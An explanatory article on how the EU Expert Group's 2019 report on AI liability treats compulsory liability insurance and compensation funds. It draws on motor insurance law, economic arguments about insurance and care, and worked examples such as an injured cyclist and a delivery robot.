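# Compulsory insurance and compensation funds in the EU Expert Group's 2019 report on liability for AI

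## How car insurance became the model for robots, up to 2018

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* is a November 2019 report on who should pay when these technologies cause harm. It is the work of the 16-member New Technologies Formation of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent panel that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up in 2018. The report has 34 key findings. Number 33 covers compulsory liability insurance, and number 34 covers compensation funds, which pay victims who cannot recover money from a liable person or an insurer.

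Compulsory insurance and compensation funds for robots were already being discussed in Brussels, both with a comparison to cars, when the Expert Group first met in June 2018. The European Parliament had suggested car-style insurance for robots, backed by a fund, in February 2017. Commission staff raised the insurance part again in April 2018. Judging the comparison requires knowing what motor insurance does for people hurt on the road and what it leaves to other parts of the law.

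### Who owes what after a road accident

Suppose a car with an automated driving system turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. She has no contract with the driver, the owner or the manufacturer, so her claim is "extra-contractual" and falls under tort law, the general law about harm to others.

She might first claim against the driver. Under fault liability, he owes her compensation only if he acted carelessly or intentionally, and she normally has to prove it, for example by showing that he ignored a prompt to take back the wheel. The European Commission staff document *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018) describes fault as the general rule in most countries, but notes that national law sometimes reverses the burden of proof, so that the defendant has to show he was careful.

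The cyclist may find it easier to claim against the car's holder, the person who keeps it on the road. Many countries put the holder under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm from a risky thing or activity whether or not anyone was careless. The cyclist then has to prove little more than her injury and that the car caused it. The usual justification is that the holder created the risk and benefits from it.

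An EU directive of 1985 also made manufacturers liable for defective products, whether or not they were careless. In a separate report on that directive, the European Commission (2018) summarised the harm it covers as personal injury, plus damage above €500 to property mainly for private use. The manufacturer's liability is also strict, but it is much harder on the victim than the holder's, because the cyclist has to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the collision. The Expert Group observed that finding a software bug can be difficult and costly, and more so if the system has changed through updates or its own learning.

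None of these rules ensures that the person who owes compensation can pay it. Liability insurance addresses this by paying what the policyholder owes to people they have harmed. It is also called third-party insurance, as opposed to first-party insurance, such as a fire policy on one's own house. Insurance is compulsory when the law requires people to hold such cover before carrying on an activity. Ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so if the cyclist has no valid claim against the driver or the holder, the insurer owes the cyclist nothing.

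### How EU motor insurance works

The EU has had rules on compulsory motor insurance since 1972. The version that everyone in the robot debate had in mind is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), usually called the Motor Insurance Directive, which merged five earlier directives into one text. (A directive instructs member states to reach a result through their own legislation.)

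Article 3 requires each member state to make sure that insurance covers civil liability for the use of vehicles normally based on its territory, for both injuries and property damage. Article 5 lets states exempt certain owners and types of vehicle if they arrange for someone else to compensate victims. *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, gives the minimum cover for injuries as €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person, and for property damage as €1.3 million per accident.

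Article 18 gives the cyclist a direct action, which means she can claim from the insurer without first suing the driver or the holder. The lawmakers' stated reason was to settle claims quickly and avoid expensive court cases. Several other articles protect her from terms in the policy. The insurer cannot make her bear an excess, the part of a loss that a policyholder often pays personally. It also cannot reject her claim because the driver had no licence or the vehicle broke the technical safety rules, since Article 13 makes such exclusions void against victims. Within three months of her claim, the insurer must make a reasoned offer or, if it disputes the claim or the amount is still unclear, give a reasoned reply. Article 10 requires a national guarantee body to compensate victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

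Recourse is the right of whoever has paid the victim to recover the money from someone else who is responsible. If a defect caused the crash, the motor insurer may want its money back from the manufacturer. The directive leaves that claim to national law. The Expert Group noted that, in practice, the motor insurer will often bring the product liability case. This is a large part of the scheme's appeal for complicated technology, because the cyclist is paid on the simple claim against the holder, and the insurer, which has engineers and lawyers, takes on the difficult argument about the software afterwards.

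These rules harmonise insurance cover but not liability, which each country still regulates for itself. The difference matters a great deal for automated cars. Germany holds the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, and its legislature deliberately kept that rule when it adapted the road traffic act to automated vehicles. Malta generally relies on fault, according to the Expert Group's survey. Poland does so for collisions and Spain for damage to property, while Italy's traffic regime depends on the involvement of a driver. The cyclist would therefore have the same minimum cover in Malta as in Germany. But if the software was steering and no human was careless, she could have no claim against the motor insurer in Malta, even if it was solvent.

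Countries have filled these gaps in different ways. Dutch law excludes passengers from strict traffic liability, but in April 2017 the Dutch insurers' association announced that motor insurers would compensate them anyway. The United Kingdom, then still a member state, went further with its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident and the owner liable if the vehicle is uninsured. The act changed the liability rule along with the insurance rule, which the EU directive has never done. Italy and Spain required insurance from anyone who wanted to test automated cars on public roads.

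### The Parliament's resolution of February 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution of 16 February 2017, proposed a version of the scheme for robots. The Legal Affairs Committee had prepared the text in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), with Mady Delvaux as rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting. Parliament worried that a robot able to make its own decisions might cause harm that nobody could trace to a particular person, and that existing rules would then fail to identify who should pay.

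Point 57 suggests compulsory insurance, as for cars, as "a possible solution" to that difficulty. But it notes that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas insurance for robots should take account of all potential responsibilities in the chain. A motor policy attaches to the use of one vehicle, and an insurer can price it from long experience of drivers. A robot policy would have to cover the designers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the robot's behaviour, and their shares of the risk may be hard to separate even after an accident.

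Point 58 adds that a fund could supplement the insurance, again as with cars, for damage without cover. In point 59 the European Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of options when assessing future legislation:

- compulsory insurance "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots", with producers or owners taking out the policy;
- a compensation fund that would do more than fill in where insurance is missing;
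- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund, or who jointly take out insurance;
- either one general fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category, with contributions due once, at the market launch, or periodically over the robot's lifetime;
- a registration number linking each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who contributed and where the limits lie;
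- in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

Only the first of these is close to existing motor insurance. Limited liability for contributors goes well beyond it, because victims would lose part of their claim against the people responsible in return for money in a shared fund. It is not entirely clear how much they would lose. Point 52 rules out restricting the type or extent of compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the damage, but it makes an exception for property damage, and the registration proposal also mentions limits for property damage. Injured people would therefore probably have kept their full claims.

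Electronic personality also depended on insurance or a fund, because a robot owns nothing and could not otherwise pay for damage it was "responsible" for. This is presumably why the idea comes at the end of a list about insurance and funds. In point 56, Parliament also said that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human.

The annex to the resolution is much firmer than the numbered points. In it, the Parliament recommends that an insurance scheme "should be established", possibly by requiring producers to insure the robots they make, and that a fund should supplement it. Readers can therefore quote the same document as support for a tentative idea about some robots or for a general mandate on manufacturers, and insurers took it as the latter. On the day of the vote, Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, objected to what he called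 a "blanket compulsory insurance scheme", as reported in EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017). His description is fairly accurate for the annex but unfair to point 59, which refers to specific categories of robots.

The resolution created no duty to insure anything. In the EU the Commission proposes legislation, and Insurance Journal (2017) explained that the Commission could ignore the recommendation if it gave reasons.

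### The Commission's question in April 2018

Commission staff addressed liability in a working document of 25 April 2018, which accompanied the Commission's broader policy paper on artificial intelligence. They called it a first mapping of the problem and said it contained no political commitments. Much of it consists of worked cases, which help show how far the motor insurance model can be applied.

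The car insurance model applies easily to machines that resemble vehicles. If a fully automated car injures someone, Commission staff reasoned, the victim can claim against the holder, the motor insurer will usually pay, and national law may let the insurer claim against the manufacturer. Similarly, a delivery drone can reasonably count as an aircraft, and in most countries its operator would be strictly liable if it dropped a parcel on somebody. EU law already required air carriers and aircraft operators to hold liability insurance.

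Liability is much harder to assign in a smart home than in a car accident. In the European Commission's example, one firm makes the smoke detector and another the thermostat, different shops sell them, an application analyses the data and an internet provider connects everything. The application switches the detector off to save electricity, and a fire destroys the house and damages the neighbour's. No single "holder" is strictly liable for the whole system, so the neighbour would in general have to prove wrongdoing by the home owner or a defect in a particular device. The owner's fire insurer will probably pay for the house, but if it seeks reimbursement it will have much the same trouble finding the cause as the owner would. Recourse, which in the motor scheme was supposed to pass the hard technical question to a party capable of answering it, may therefore be of little use here.

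As one option among several, the staff suggested discussing a duty to insure like the one car owners have. It could fall on producers, software providers, service operators, traders, bodies that certify products and companies that run infrastructure. The aim was to protect victims if the liable person became insolvent. The staff raised the idea in a passage about strict liability for AI-powered devices, but they treated the choice between fault and strict liability as a fundamental question still to explore. They also left open which actors would insure, for how much, and against what kind of liability.

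### The Expert Group

The same document passed these open questions to a new body, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission had set up in March 2018 in two formations. One worked on the 1985 product liability directive. The other, the New Technologies Formation, looked at liability law more widely and alone wrote the 2019 report. The Commission's departments for industry, digital technology and justice ran this second formation together, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts*, a notice from CLEPA, the European car-parts suppliers' association. The call for members, as Cyberwatching.eu summarised it, asked for help in developing principles to guide possible changes to EU and national law. Applications closed on 30 April 2018.

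The experts had to assess "whether and to what extent existing liability schemes are adapted" to artificial intelligence, advanced robotics, connected devices and cybersecurity problems. They also had to consider whether the law gave investors enough stability and users enough trust for the technologies to spread. Where they found shortcomings, they could recommend changes that went beyond existing legal instruments. The main restriction was that they could consider only extra-contractual liability, not safety rules or technical standards, so they could discuss who should pay for a drone accident but not how safe a drone must be before it flies.

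The formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. Its members came from eleven EU countries, including the United Kingdom, and several specialised in comparing European liability laws. Bernhard Koch and Ernst Karner of Austria and Piotr Machnikowski of Poland, for instance, had each edited books in the field. Christiane Wendehorst, Gerald Spindler and Ryan Abbott were also members. A law firm, Cooley (UK), and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid attended as observers from the product liability formation. Technical experts helped the members examine two kinds of vehicle, autonomous cars and drones, as well as smart homes, autonomous healthcare applications, blockchain, and algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors.

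According to a notice on its opening page, the Expert Group's report reflects only its authors' views, and the Commission takes no responsibility for its use. Neither the Commission nor any member state therefore had to act on what the experts wrote about insurance or funds.

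## The 2019 report on compulsory insurance and strict liability

The Expert Group gave compulsory insurance a smaller role than the European Parliament had in 2017. The group wrote that an insurance scheme "cannot completely replace clear and fair liability rules". Most of its 34 findings therefore concern who is liable and what the victim has to prove, and insurance comes second to last. In their overview of the options, the experts first listed strict liability for operators, product liability and changes to fault liability, then added that an insurance requirement "may be necessary in some cases".

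They gave two reasons for this order. The first is that insurers themselves need liability rules. For instance, a motor insurer that has paid a victim can recover money from the car's producer only because product liability law makes producers liable for defects. If compulsory insurance replaced those rules, the loss would stay with the insurer that sold the policy.

The second reason is safety, since people with insurance have less to lose from an accident. The Expert Group wanted insurance to affect the duty of care as little as possible. It was firmer about very high or catastrophic risks, which it said "need to be insured" so that victims of serious damage receive compensation.

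### Two tests and four machines

Under finding 9, strict liability is appropriate if, for example, a technology operates in non-private environments and "may typically cause significant harm". Significance depends on how often harm may occur and how severe it may be. A technology's novelty alone does not justify strict liability. For the time being, the Expert Group mainly had in mind things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones, and objects above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery and cleaning robots.

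Under Finding 33, on insurance, the more frequent or severe the potential harm, and the less likely the operator is to be able to compensate victims individually, "the more suitable mandatory liability insurance for such risks may be". The finding sets no threshold. The accompanying text says only that a mandate may be advisable for "certain" technologies, particularly where the risk is highly significant and those who cause harm probably could not pay all their victims from their own funds, other financial securities or voluntary self-insurance.

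The report's executive summary omits the condition about ability to pay. It says that compulsory insurance "could" help wherever third parties face an increased risk of harm, which is close to the test for strict liability. Anyone who reads only the summary could easily conclude that compulsory insurance and strict liability go together.

The Expert Group did not apply finding 33 to particular machines, but its reasoning gives fairly clear answers for some of them:

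| Machine | Strict liability (finding 9) | Compulsory insurance (finding 33) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A start-up's delivery robot | Yes, if it is heavy and fast enough | Strong case, since one bad accident could bankrupt the firm |
| A wealthy firm's fleet of automated cars | Yes | Weaker case, since the firm can probably pay |
| A smart kettle | Typically no | Weak case, though a fire could cost more than the owner has |
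| A surgical robot | Probably no | Depends on the hospital's means |

The car fleet is the clearest case where the answers on strict liability and compulsory insurance differ. The cars are as dangerous to a cyclist as anyone else's, so strict liability applies, but a firm with billions in the bank can pay her without an insurer. EU motor law requires insurance for the cars anyway, with some exemptions. Finding 33 would not change that, but it adds little reason for the requirement. The firm's wealth is less reassuring, however, if one faulty software update could make hundreds of cars crash in the same week.

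The Expert Group thought strict liability might not be appropriate for surgical robots, because they stay in one place, expose only a narrow range of people, and are used on patients who usually have a contract with the hospital. The Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer gave members of the European Parliament a similar explanation in January 2020. He counted surgical devices as low risk because they expose "only" the patient, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a note of the meeting by the trade association Eurosmart. He also said that a high-risk system had to be fully autonomous, which finding 9 does not require.

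But a surgical error can cause very severe harm, and a small private clinic may be unable to pay for a lifetime of care. Finding 33 could therefore support compulsory insurance for the clinic without strict liability. The clinic would still have some liability to insure. The Expert Group argued that a hospital whose robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen should be liable as it would be for a human doctor's comparable misconduct. National laws already require liability insurance for some professions whose members are liable only for fault.

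Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a smart-home application could burn down a house and kill guests who never accepted the risk, and they see no reason why the private location should matter. They call the risk test circular because the Expert Group never specified how severe or frequent the harm must be, and they doubt that anyone has the data to measure the risk for new technologies. They also point out that the emphasis on weight and speed leaves out software that does serious damage without moving, such as diagnostic or trading systems.

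These criticisms also apply to finding 33, since it relies on the same two quantities. A kettle fire is rare but severe, and few households could pay for a neighbour's house. Still, requiring kettle owners to buy liability insurance would probably achieve little. If a defect in the kettle caused the fire, the owner would seldom be liable, so the policy would seldom pay.

### Protecting victims and pricing the risk

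Lawyers usually justify compulsory insurance as protection for victims if the liable person becomes insolvent. The Expert Group noted that economists emphasise that it makes people bear the cost of the risks they create. The group took this rationale from Faure's *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance* (2006). Faure even says that, from an economic perspective, compensating victims is not a goal of accident law.

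The economic argument starts with parties who cannot pay in full what they legally owe, whom *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls "judgment proof". Their inability to pay affects safety as well as compensation. Suppose a strictly liable operator has assets of €200,000 and runs a robot with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €2 million of harm. A precaution costing €500 a year would halve that chance.

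The expected harm is €2,000 a year without the precaution and €1,000 with it. The precaution costs €500, less than the harm it prevents, so the operator ought to take it. But an uninsured operator can lose at most €200,000, so its own expected loss is only €200 a year without the precaution and €100 with it. The operator skips the precaution because it would save only €100 by spending €500.

Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full €2 million. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a premium that reflects the risk would be €2,000 without the precaution and €1,000 with it. The operator now saves €1,000 in premiums by spending €500 on the precaution, as society does.

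This only works if the insurer can tell whether the operator takes the precaution. If it cannot, it has to charge the same premium either way, presumably €2,000, and a fully covered operator gains nothing from being careful. Insurance then makes matters slightly worse, because if the precaution cost €80, an uninsured operator would buy it to save €100, but an insured one would not. Shavell (2005) proves more generally, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that required cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

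Even a flat premium discourages activities that do more harm than good. If the robot earns €1,200 a year, an uninsured operator whose own expected loss is only €200 will run it, although it causes €2,000 of expected harm. A €2,000 premium makes running it unprofitable. However, as Shavell points out, a premium can also exclude people whose activity is worthwhile but who cannot afford the cover. Firms have less of this problem if they can borrow against future earnings, though that may be of little help to a start-up that has no earnings yet.

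Without insurance, strict liability can also give an operator less reason to take precautions than fault liability does. Under fault liability, an operator who takes the required precaution owes nothing if an accident still happens. In the example, the precaution would then save the operator the whole €200, instead of €100 under strict liability. This would still not justify spending €500 on the precaution, but it would justify spending €150, while a saving of €100 would not. Faure concludes that introducing strict liability is efficient only with some guarantee of solvency, such as compulsory insurance. The advantage of fault liability is probably smaller for AI than in this example, since an operator may reasonably expect that victims will fail to prove fault. But the argument suggests that a legislator who applies the test in finding 9 to a poorly funded start-up should consider finding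 33 at the same time.

An insurer's ability to observe a robot operator's precautions depends largely on data. The Expert Group expected insurers to rely less on historical claims and more on detailed risk profiles, including data that machines log or stream in real time, and called insurers' access to data "very pertinent". It separately recommended that producers build in logging where this is appropriate and proportionate. If an insurer can see from the logs that an operator installs updates late or runs a robot too fast, it can charge a higher premium. But the group did not propose a right for insurers to see the logs.

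### When nobody will sell the policy

The Expert Group warned legislators against automatically requiring insurance for an activity "without a careful analysis of whether it is really needed". An operator may be able to cover its expected losses itself. Insurers may decline to cover a new technology because they have too little experience of accidents to calculate a price. If the law still requires proof of insurance before anyone can use the technology, it effectively bans it.

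Bertolini and Episcopo make the same point and add that a technology may have too few users to spread the risk. The start-up's delivery robot has the strongest case for compulsory insurance in the table, but it is new, with a short accident record and perhaps a few dozen machines in operation. Under Finding 33, a legislator can judge how desirable insurance is, but has to check separately whether anyone sells it.

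Faure compares two laws from 1990 that required financial security. Germany's Environmental Liability Act seems to have run into trouble because it depended on insurers' willingness to provide cover. Under the US Oil Pollution Act, the market responded with new products, which Faure attributes to stronger competition among American insurers. Where there are few insurers, a mandate lets them decide who may do business, making them what he calls the "licensor" of the activity. He thinks forcing them to accept every customer would not solve this, because refusing bad risks is one of their main ways of making customers careful.

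One remedy in the report is a fixed cap on liability, which the legislator would adjust regularly. A cap makes the insurer's worst case predictable, but it leaves part of the loss with the victim and weakens the incentive to take precautions that insurance was supposed to create. In the example, with a €1 million cap, the precaution reduces the premium from €1,000 to €500, so the operator only breaks even on it. With any lower cap, the operator would skip the precaution again. A victim who could prove fault might still recover the rest, because the Expert Group wanted fault claims to remain available alongside strict liability.

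Legislators could also require financial security without insisting on insurance, so an operator might offer a bank guarantee, a bond or its own reserves. Faure prefers this approach and would let the authority that licenses an activity set the amount and check the security case by case. This suits the wealthy car firm well but does less for a start-up with €200,000, since a bank will want something in return for guaranteeing €2 million. Shavell finds that a simple minimum-assets rule can be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because it does not weaken the incentives of those who meet it, although it works by barring everyone else from the activity.

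The Expert Group suggested that catastrophes might require a public-private partnership, and cited American nuclear power. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (updated July 2025), plant owners buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every licensee contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, which provides a second layer of about $15 billion. If that runs out, Congress has to decide whether further relief is required. Much of the money thus comes from other operators in the same industry, and it is hard to imagine a few dozen robot start-ups supporting each other in this way.

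### What the report took from motor insurance

The Expert Group cited experience in some fields, "mostly motorised traffic", as evidence that compulsory insurance can work well under certain conditions. It then listed the sectors that insurers consider most suitable: transport, industries with a high potential for injury or environmental damage, hazardous activities and certain professions.

The experts then borrowed two features of motor insurance for robots. One is the victim's direct action against the insurer, which "may also be advisable" where the risks are comparable to those of motor traffic. That would include the delivery robot but probably not the surgical one. The other is a body that pays when the technology is uninsured or unidentified, for which the experts named Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive as a possible model. They did not propose copying the directive's rules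 on minimum cover, policy terms or deadlines.

The Expert Group also recommended that insurers providing any compulsory cover have recourse "against the tortfeasor", the person responsible for the harm. This presumably means other responsible parties, such as the producer of a defective robot, and perhaps a policyholder who broke the terms of the policy. It cannot sensibly mean the policyholder in every case, because a policy whose payouts the policyholder had to repay would be little more than a loan.

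Motor insurance has been a less clear success than the Expert Group implied. Faure cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which found that compulsory insurance in the United States made drivers less careful and increased traffic deaths. Injured people who were compensated still benefited, but the finding suggests that even in the best-known case, insurers did not fully solve the problem of monitoring how carefully people drive.

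### Who buys the policy

Under finding 10, strict liability falls on the operator, the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. The Expert Group chose this term after a long discussion of whether the owner or the producer should be liable. The owner decides when and where to use an automated car, but the producer may be better placed to prevent accidents. If producers had to buy the insurance, owners would still pay for it through the price of the car.

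A technology can have two operators. The frontend operator mainly decides on its use, such as the private owner of an automated car who takes it shopping. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supports it, for example by updating the maps and software. Under Finding 11, the operator with more control over the risk is strictly liable. The Expert Group did not want to compare the two operators' benefits, which are often very difficult to quantify.

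Control is also hard to compare, which is a practical problem for insurance. A court can decide after an accident whether the owner or the software company had more control, but somebody has to buy the policy beforehand. The robot may operate uninsured if each expects the other to be liable, or they may both pay to insure against the same accident if both are cautious.

Bertolini and Episcopo object that the operator rule complicates litigation. The producer remains liable under product liability law, so the rule adds defendants without removing any. After a crash, the victim might have to consider the producer, the backend operator, the owner and the driver. The cost of sorting out their shares could deter people with small claims. It could also lead victims to sue the weakest party, such as the car's owner, who may lack the money to pursue the others afterwards. Bertolini and Episcopo want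 the law to provide a "single entry point" for claims, a party that can insure itself and spread the cost through its prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) renews the argument and proposes one strictly liable operator for high-risk systems.

The Expert Group wrote that the legislator should "ideally" define which operator is liable in which circumstances, and decide the insurance arrangements at the same time. For cars at the two highest levels of automation, for instance, the law could hold liable the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. That provider would buy the insurance and recover the premiums through its fees. If several companies provided backend services, the law would require one of them to be the responsible operator for each car.

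The objection would be much weaker if the law designated one operator and let victims claim directly from its insurer. The cyclist could then claim from that insurer and leave it to pursue the other defendants. But the Expert Group offered designation as an ideal and an example, outside its numbered findings, so a legislator could adopt finding 11 without it. The producer would also remain a separate defendant, which matters if the operator's liability is capped or the insurer disputes the claim.

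The Expert Group rejected legal personality for autonomous systems, using the example of a fully autonomous car that owes compensation in its own name. Victims would get money only if someone paid the premiums for the car's insurance or gave it assets, so somebody would still have to be chosen to pay, and the experts twice inserted "(who?)" at this point. If the assets were too small, victims would try to sue the person who benefited from the car. If they were large enough to match existing protection, the car's personality would be "a mere formality".

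Bertolini and Episcopo think this dismissal is too general. They argue that for some technologies, the single defendant they are looking for could be a registered legal entity with minimum capital and perhaps insurance. The companies behind it would hold shares and bear losses in proportion. This might be a convenient way for several companies to divide the cost. But they would still have to provide the capital and pay the premiums, and a law designating one of them as operator would also give the victim a single party to claim from.

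## The 2019 report on compensation funds

A duty to insure does not protect every victim, because some operators will ignore it and sometimes nobody will know whose machine caused an accident. Under finding 34, compensation funds "may be used" to protect people who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules "but whose claims cannot be satisfied". Such a fund pays what somebody else already owes, so it does not help people who have no claim.

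The report's executive summary mentions insurance but not compensation funds, and the explanation of finding 34 takes up less than a page. There, the Expert Group wrote that new kinds of fund were unnecessary if the liability rules it had described "function properly". This condition is demanding because those rules include the stricter ones the group was proposing. A government that rejects the stricter rules can therefore hardly cite the report as a reason for having no fund.

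Where legislators make insurance compulsory, the report considers it "advisable" to also have a fund for harm caused by uninsured or unidentified technology. It is less firm about compulsory insurance itself, which it says "may" be suitable.

The report also says it "may be advisable" to create a no-fault compensation scheme for people injured by hackers, because these victims often cannot find out who was responsible. Like schemes for victims of violent crime, it would not require them to prove that anyone was careless. The suggestion covers only serious personal injuries from cybercrimes that are offences equivalent to violent crime.

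Finding 34 is worded more broadly than this explanation. Suppose a fire in a smart home spreads next door, and the neighbour wins a judgment against the home's owner, who has no money. Her claim "cannot be satisfied", so the finding seems to cover her. But if the law does not require smart-home owners to insure, the explanation gives no reason to set up a fund. The explanation probably better reflects what the experts meant, since it describes when a fund should exist and names a model for it.

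### The model in motor insurance law

That model is Article 10 of the Motor Insurance Directive, which requires each member state to set up or authorise a body that compensates victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. The body must pay at least up to the compulsory insurance limits, so someone hit by an uninsured car has the same minimum protection as someone hit by an insured one.

Victims can apply directly to the body, which must give a reasoned reply, although Article 10 sets no deadline. Each state decides whether the body pays before or after other sources, such as social security, and how it recovers money from the person responsible. But no state may make victims prove that this person cannot or will not pay. Otherwise a victim might have to sue an uninsured driver and wait for him to go bankrupt before receiving anything.

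States may exclude people who willingly got into a vehicle that they knew was uninsured, if the body can prove that they knew. States may also limit or exclude payment for property damage by an unidentified vehicle, presumably because such claims are easy to make up. But if the body has paid someone for significant injuries from the same accident, states may not exclude payment for the property damage, though they may make the owner bear up to €500 of the loss.

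Article 10 does not specify who finances the body, so each country can choose. A levy on insurers is an obvious option, and Article 10a expressly allows one for a related purpose, compensating victims when a motor insurer becomes insolvent. *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021) added Article 10a two years after the Expert Group recommended Article 10 as a model.

A levy works well when millions of drivers share the cost, but it would be harder to apply to robots. If a country has 500 insured robots and each costs €2,000 a year to insure, their premiums total €1 million. That is less than the €1.3 million minimum cover for one injured person in motor law. A new robot fund might therefore need public money, a loan or a contribution from motor insurers to pay its first serious claim.

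### Four accidents with a delivery robot

Suppose a 40-kilogram delivery robot with a top speed of 10 km/h knocks down a pedestrian, fracturing his hip and breaking his laptop. The Motor Insurance Directive does not apply because, since its 2021 amendment, it has covered only vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or that weigh more than 25 kilograms and can exceed 14 km/h. The European Union reasoned that smaller vehicles were less likely to do serious damage and that including them would discourage innovation. Member states may still require insurance for these vehicles and let their victims use the national compensation body.

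Assume that the pedestrian's country has followed the Expert Group's suggestions. The robot's operator is strictly liable and must have insurance, victims can claim directly from the insurer, and there is a fund based on Article 10.

If the operator is insured, the insurer pays the pedestrian and can then pursue the producer if a defect caused the accident. The pedestrian could still be left without full compensation. If the law caps strict liability and his losses exceed the cap, the fund will not pay the rest, because he is not entitled to it unless he can prove fault. If the insurer is insolvent, the finding seems to cover him because he has an unsatisfied claim, but the explanation does not, because the robot was neither uninsured nor unidentified. The country would therefore need its own version of Article 10a.

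If the operator has let the policy lapse, the fund pays the pedestrian up to the minimum cover, without requiring him to sue first, and then tries to recover the money from the operator. This is the simplest use of a fund, but payment still depends on the liability rule. In a country that kept fault liability for robots, he would have no claim, and the fund would pay nothing, unless someone had been careless.

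If the robot drives off and nobody finds out whose it was, the fund should pay for the broken hip. It should also pay for the laptop, perhaps less €500, if the country counts the broken hip as a significant injury. The injured man will need some evidence that a robot hit him, such as a witness or camera footage. Strict liability is especially useful here, because he could hardly prove that an unknown operator had been careless.

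The outcome is least certain if the robot is insured but an unknown hacker steers it into the victim. The operator's insurer pays if the operator is strictly liable, but some countries' strict liability rules make an exception when a third party intervenes. Where that exception applies, the operator and his insurer owe nothing unless the operator was careless, for instance by failing to install a security update. The fund does not pay either, because the robot is identified and insured. The Expert Group thought such exceptions could be a problem with hacked vehicles and wrote that they "may have to be reconsidered", but did not say that legislators should abolish them.

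The pedestrian might still have a claim against the producer for poor security. If the robot broke a cybersecurity rule meant to prevent such attacks, the experts would shift the burden of proof to the producer. If that claim also fails, he can turn only to the cybercrime scheme. A broken hip is probably serious enough to qualify, but the scheme would not replace the laptop. It is also unclear whether the hack would count as equivalent to a violent crime if the hacker only wanted to steal the parcel.

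Motor law deals with stolen cars more simply. The insurer cannot reject a victim's claim because a thief was driving, although a state may make the Article 10 body pay instead. Some countries exclude deliberate harm from motor insurance in the most serious cases, but the preamble to the 2021 directive allows this only if victims receive compensation as close as possible to the usual amount. Although the Expert Group did not propose it, a legislator could treat the hacker like a car thief, so that the pedestrian would not have to show what kind of crime it was.

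It may also take months to establish whether a robot malfunctioned or someone hacked it. When a motor insurer and the compensation body disagree about who should pay, Article 11 of the directive requires the state to make one of them pay the victim without delay and settle with the other later. A country with a robot fund and a cybercrime scheme would need a similar rule, or the pedestrian could have to wait while the insurer, the fund and the scheme disputed who should pay.

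### Software has no number plate

When an unidentified vehicle injures someone, somebody has typically seen it drive away, so it is clear that a vehicle caused the injury but not which one. With software, victims may not even know that a program was involved. The Expert Group made this point about opaque systems in general but did not define "unidentified technology".

The operator's liability makes this less of a problem for robots, because the same operator is liable whether the cause was the map data, an update or a faulty motor. The pedestrian still needs to know which robot hit him.

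A home with a dozen connected devices is harder, because if a hacker gets in through one of them, the resident knows every device in the house but may not know which one the hacker used. The experts' proposals on proof would help her in some situations. If she can show that her kettle broke a cybersecurity rule, its producer would have to prove that another device was to blame. If the devices form a "commercial and technological unit", and she can show that at least one of them caused the damage in a way that creates liability, all the potentially liable providers would be liable together.

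If neither applies, one could reasonably say that an unidentified technology harmed her. But a fund that accepted such claims would have trouble checking them, and under the Expert Group's approach it would exist only if insurance were compulsory for household devices.

Registration would help victims identify physical machines. The European Parliament (2017) had proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots, possibly run by a new EU agency. A witness could then note down the number on the side of a delivery robot. It would be harder to number a program that runs as thousands of copies and changes with every update. The number would have to identify the version and the company running it, and victims would need some way to see the number. The logs that the Expert Group wanted producers to build in could contain this information, but a victim would first have to know whose logs to ask for.

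### Funds for people without a claim

In a footnote, the Expert Group mentioned broader proposals, including the European Parliament's idea of limiting the liability of those who pay into a fund. It did not adopt them or discuss them in detail. Finding 34, unlike the Parliament's idea, does not limit the victim's claim against the people responsible.

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue that some victims may have no claim, because liability generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. Some machine-learning systems, they argue, fail in ways nobody could foresee. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a program on ten pictures of wolves and ten of huskies. Every wolf picture had snow in the background, so the program learned to recognise snow and mistook huskies in snow for wolves. The researchers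 had planned this error, but a similar one in a medical or driving system might surprise everyone.

They propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled partly on the schemes that protect deposits when a bank fails. A scheme would pay when a lawsuit would probably fail because the harm was unforeseeable, or when suing would be too expensive or complicated. Anyone who accepted the money would give up the right to sue. AI companies would have to take part, since a voluntary scheme might attract mainly the least reliable ones. The companies would pay in advance, sector by sector, without help from taxpayers or users.

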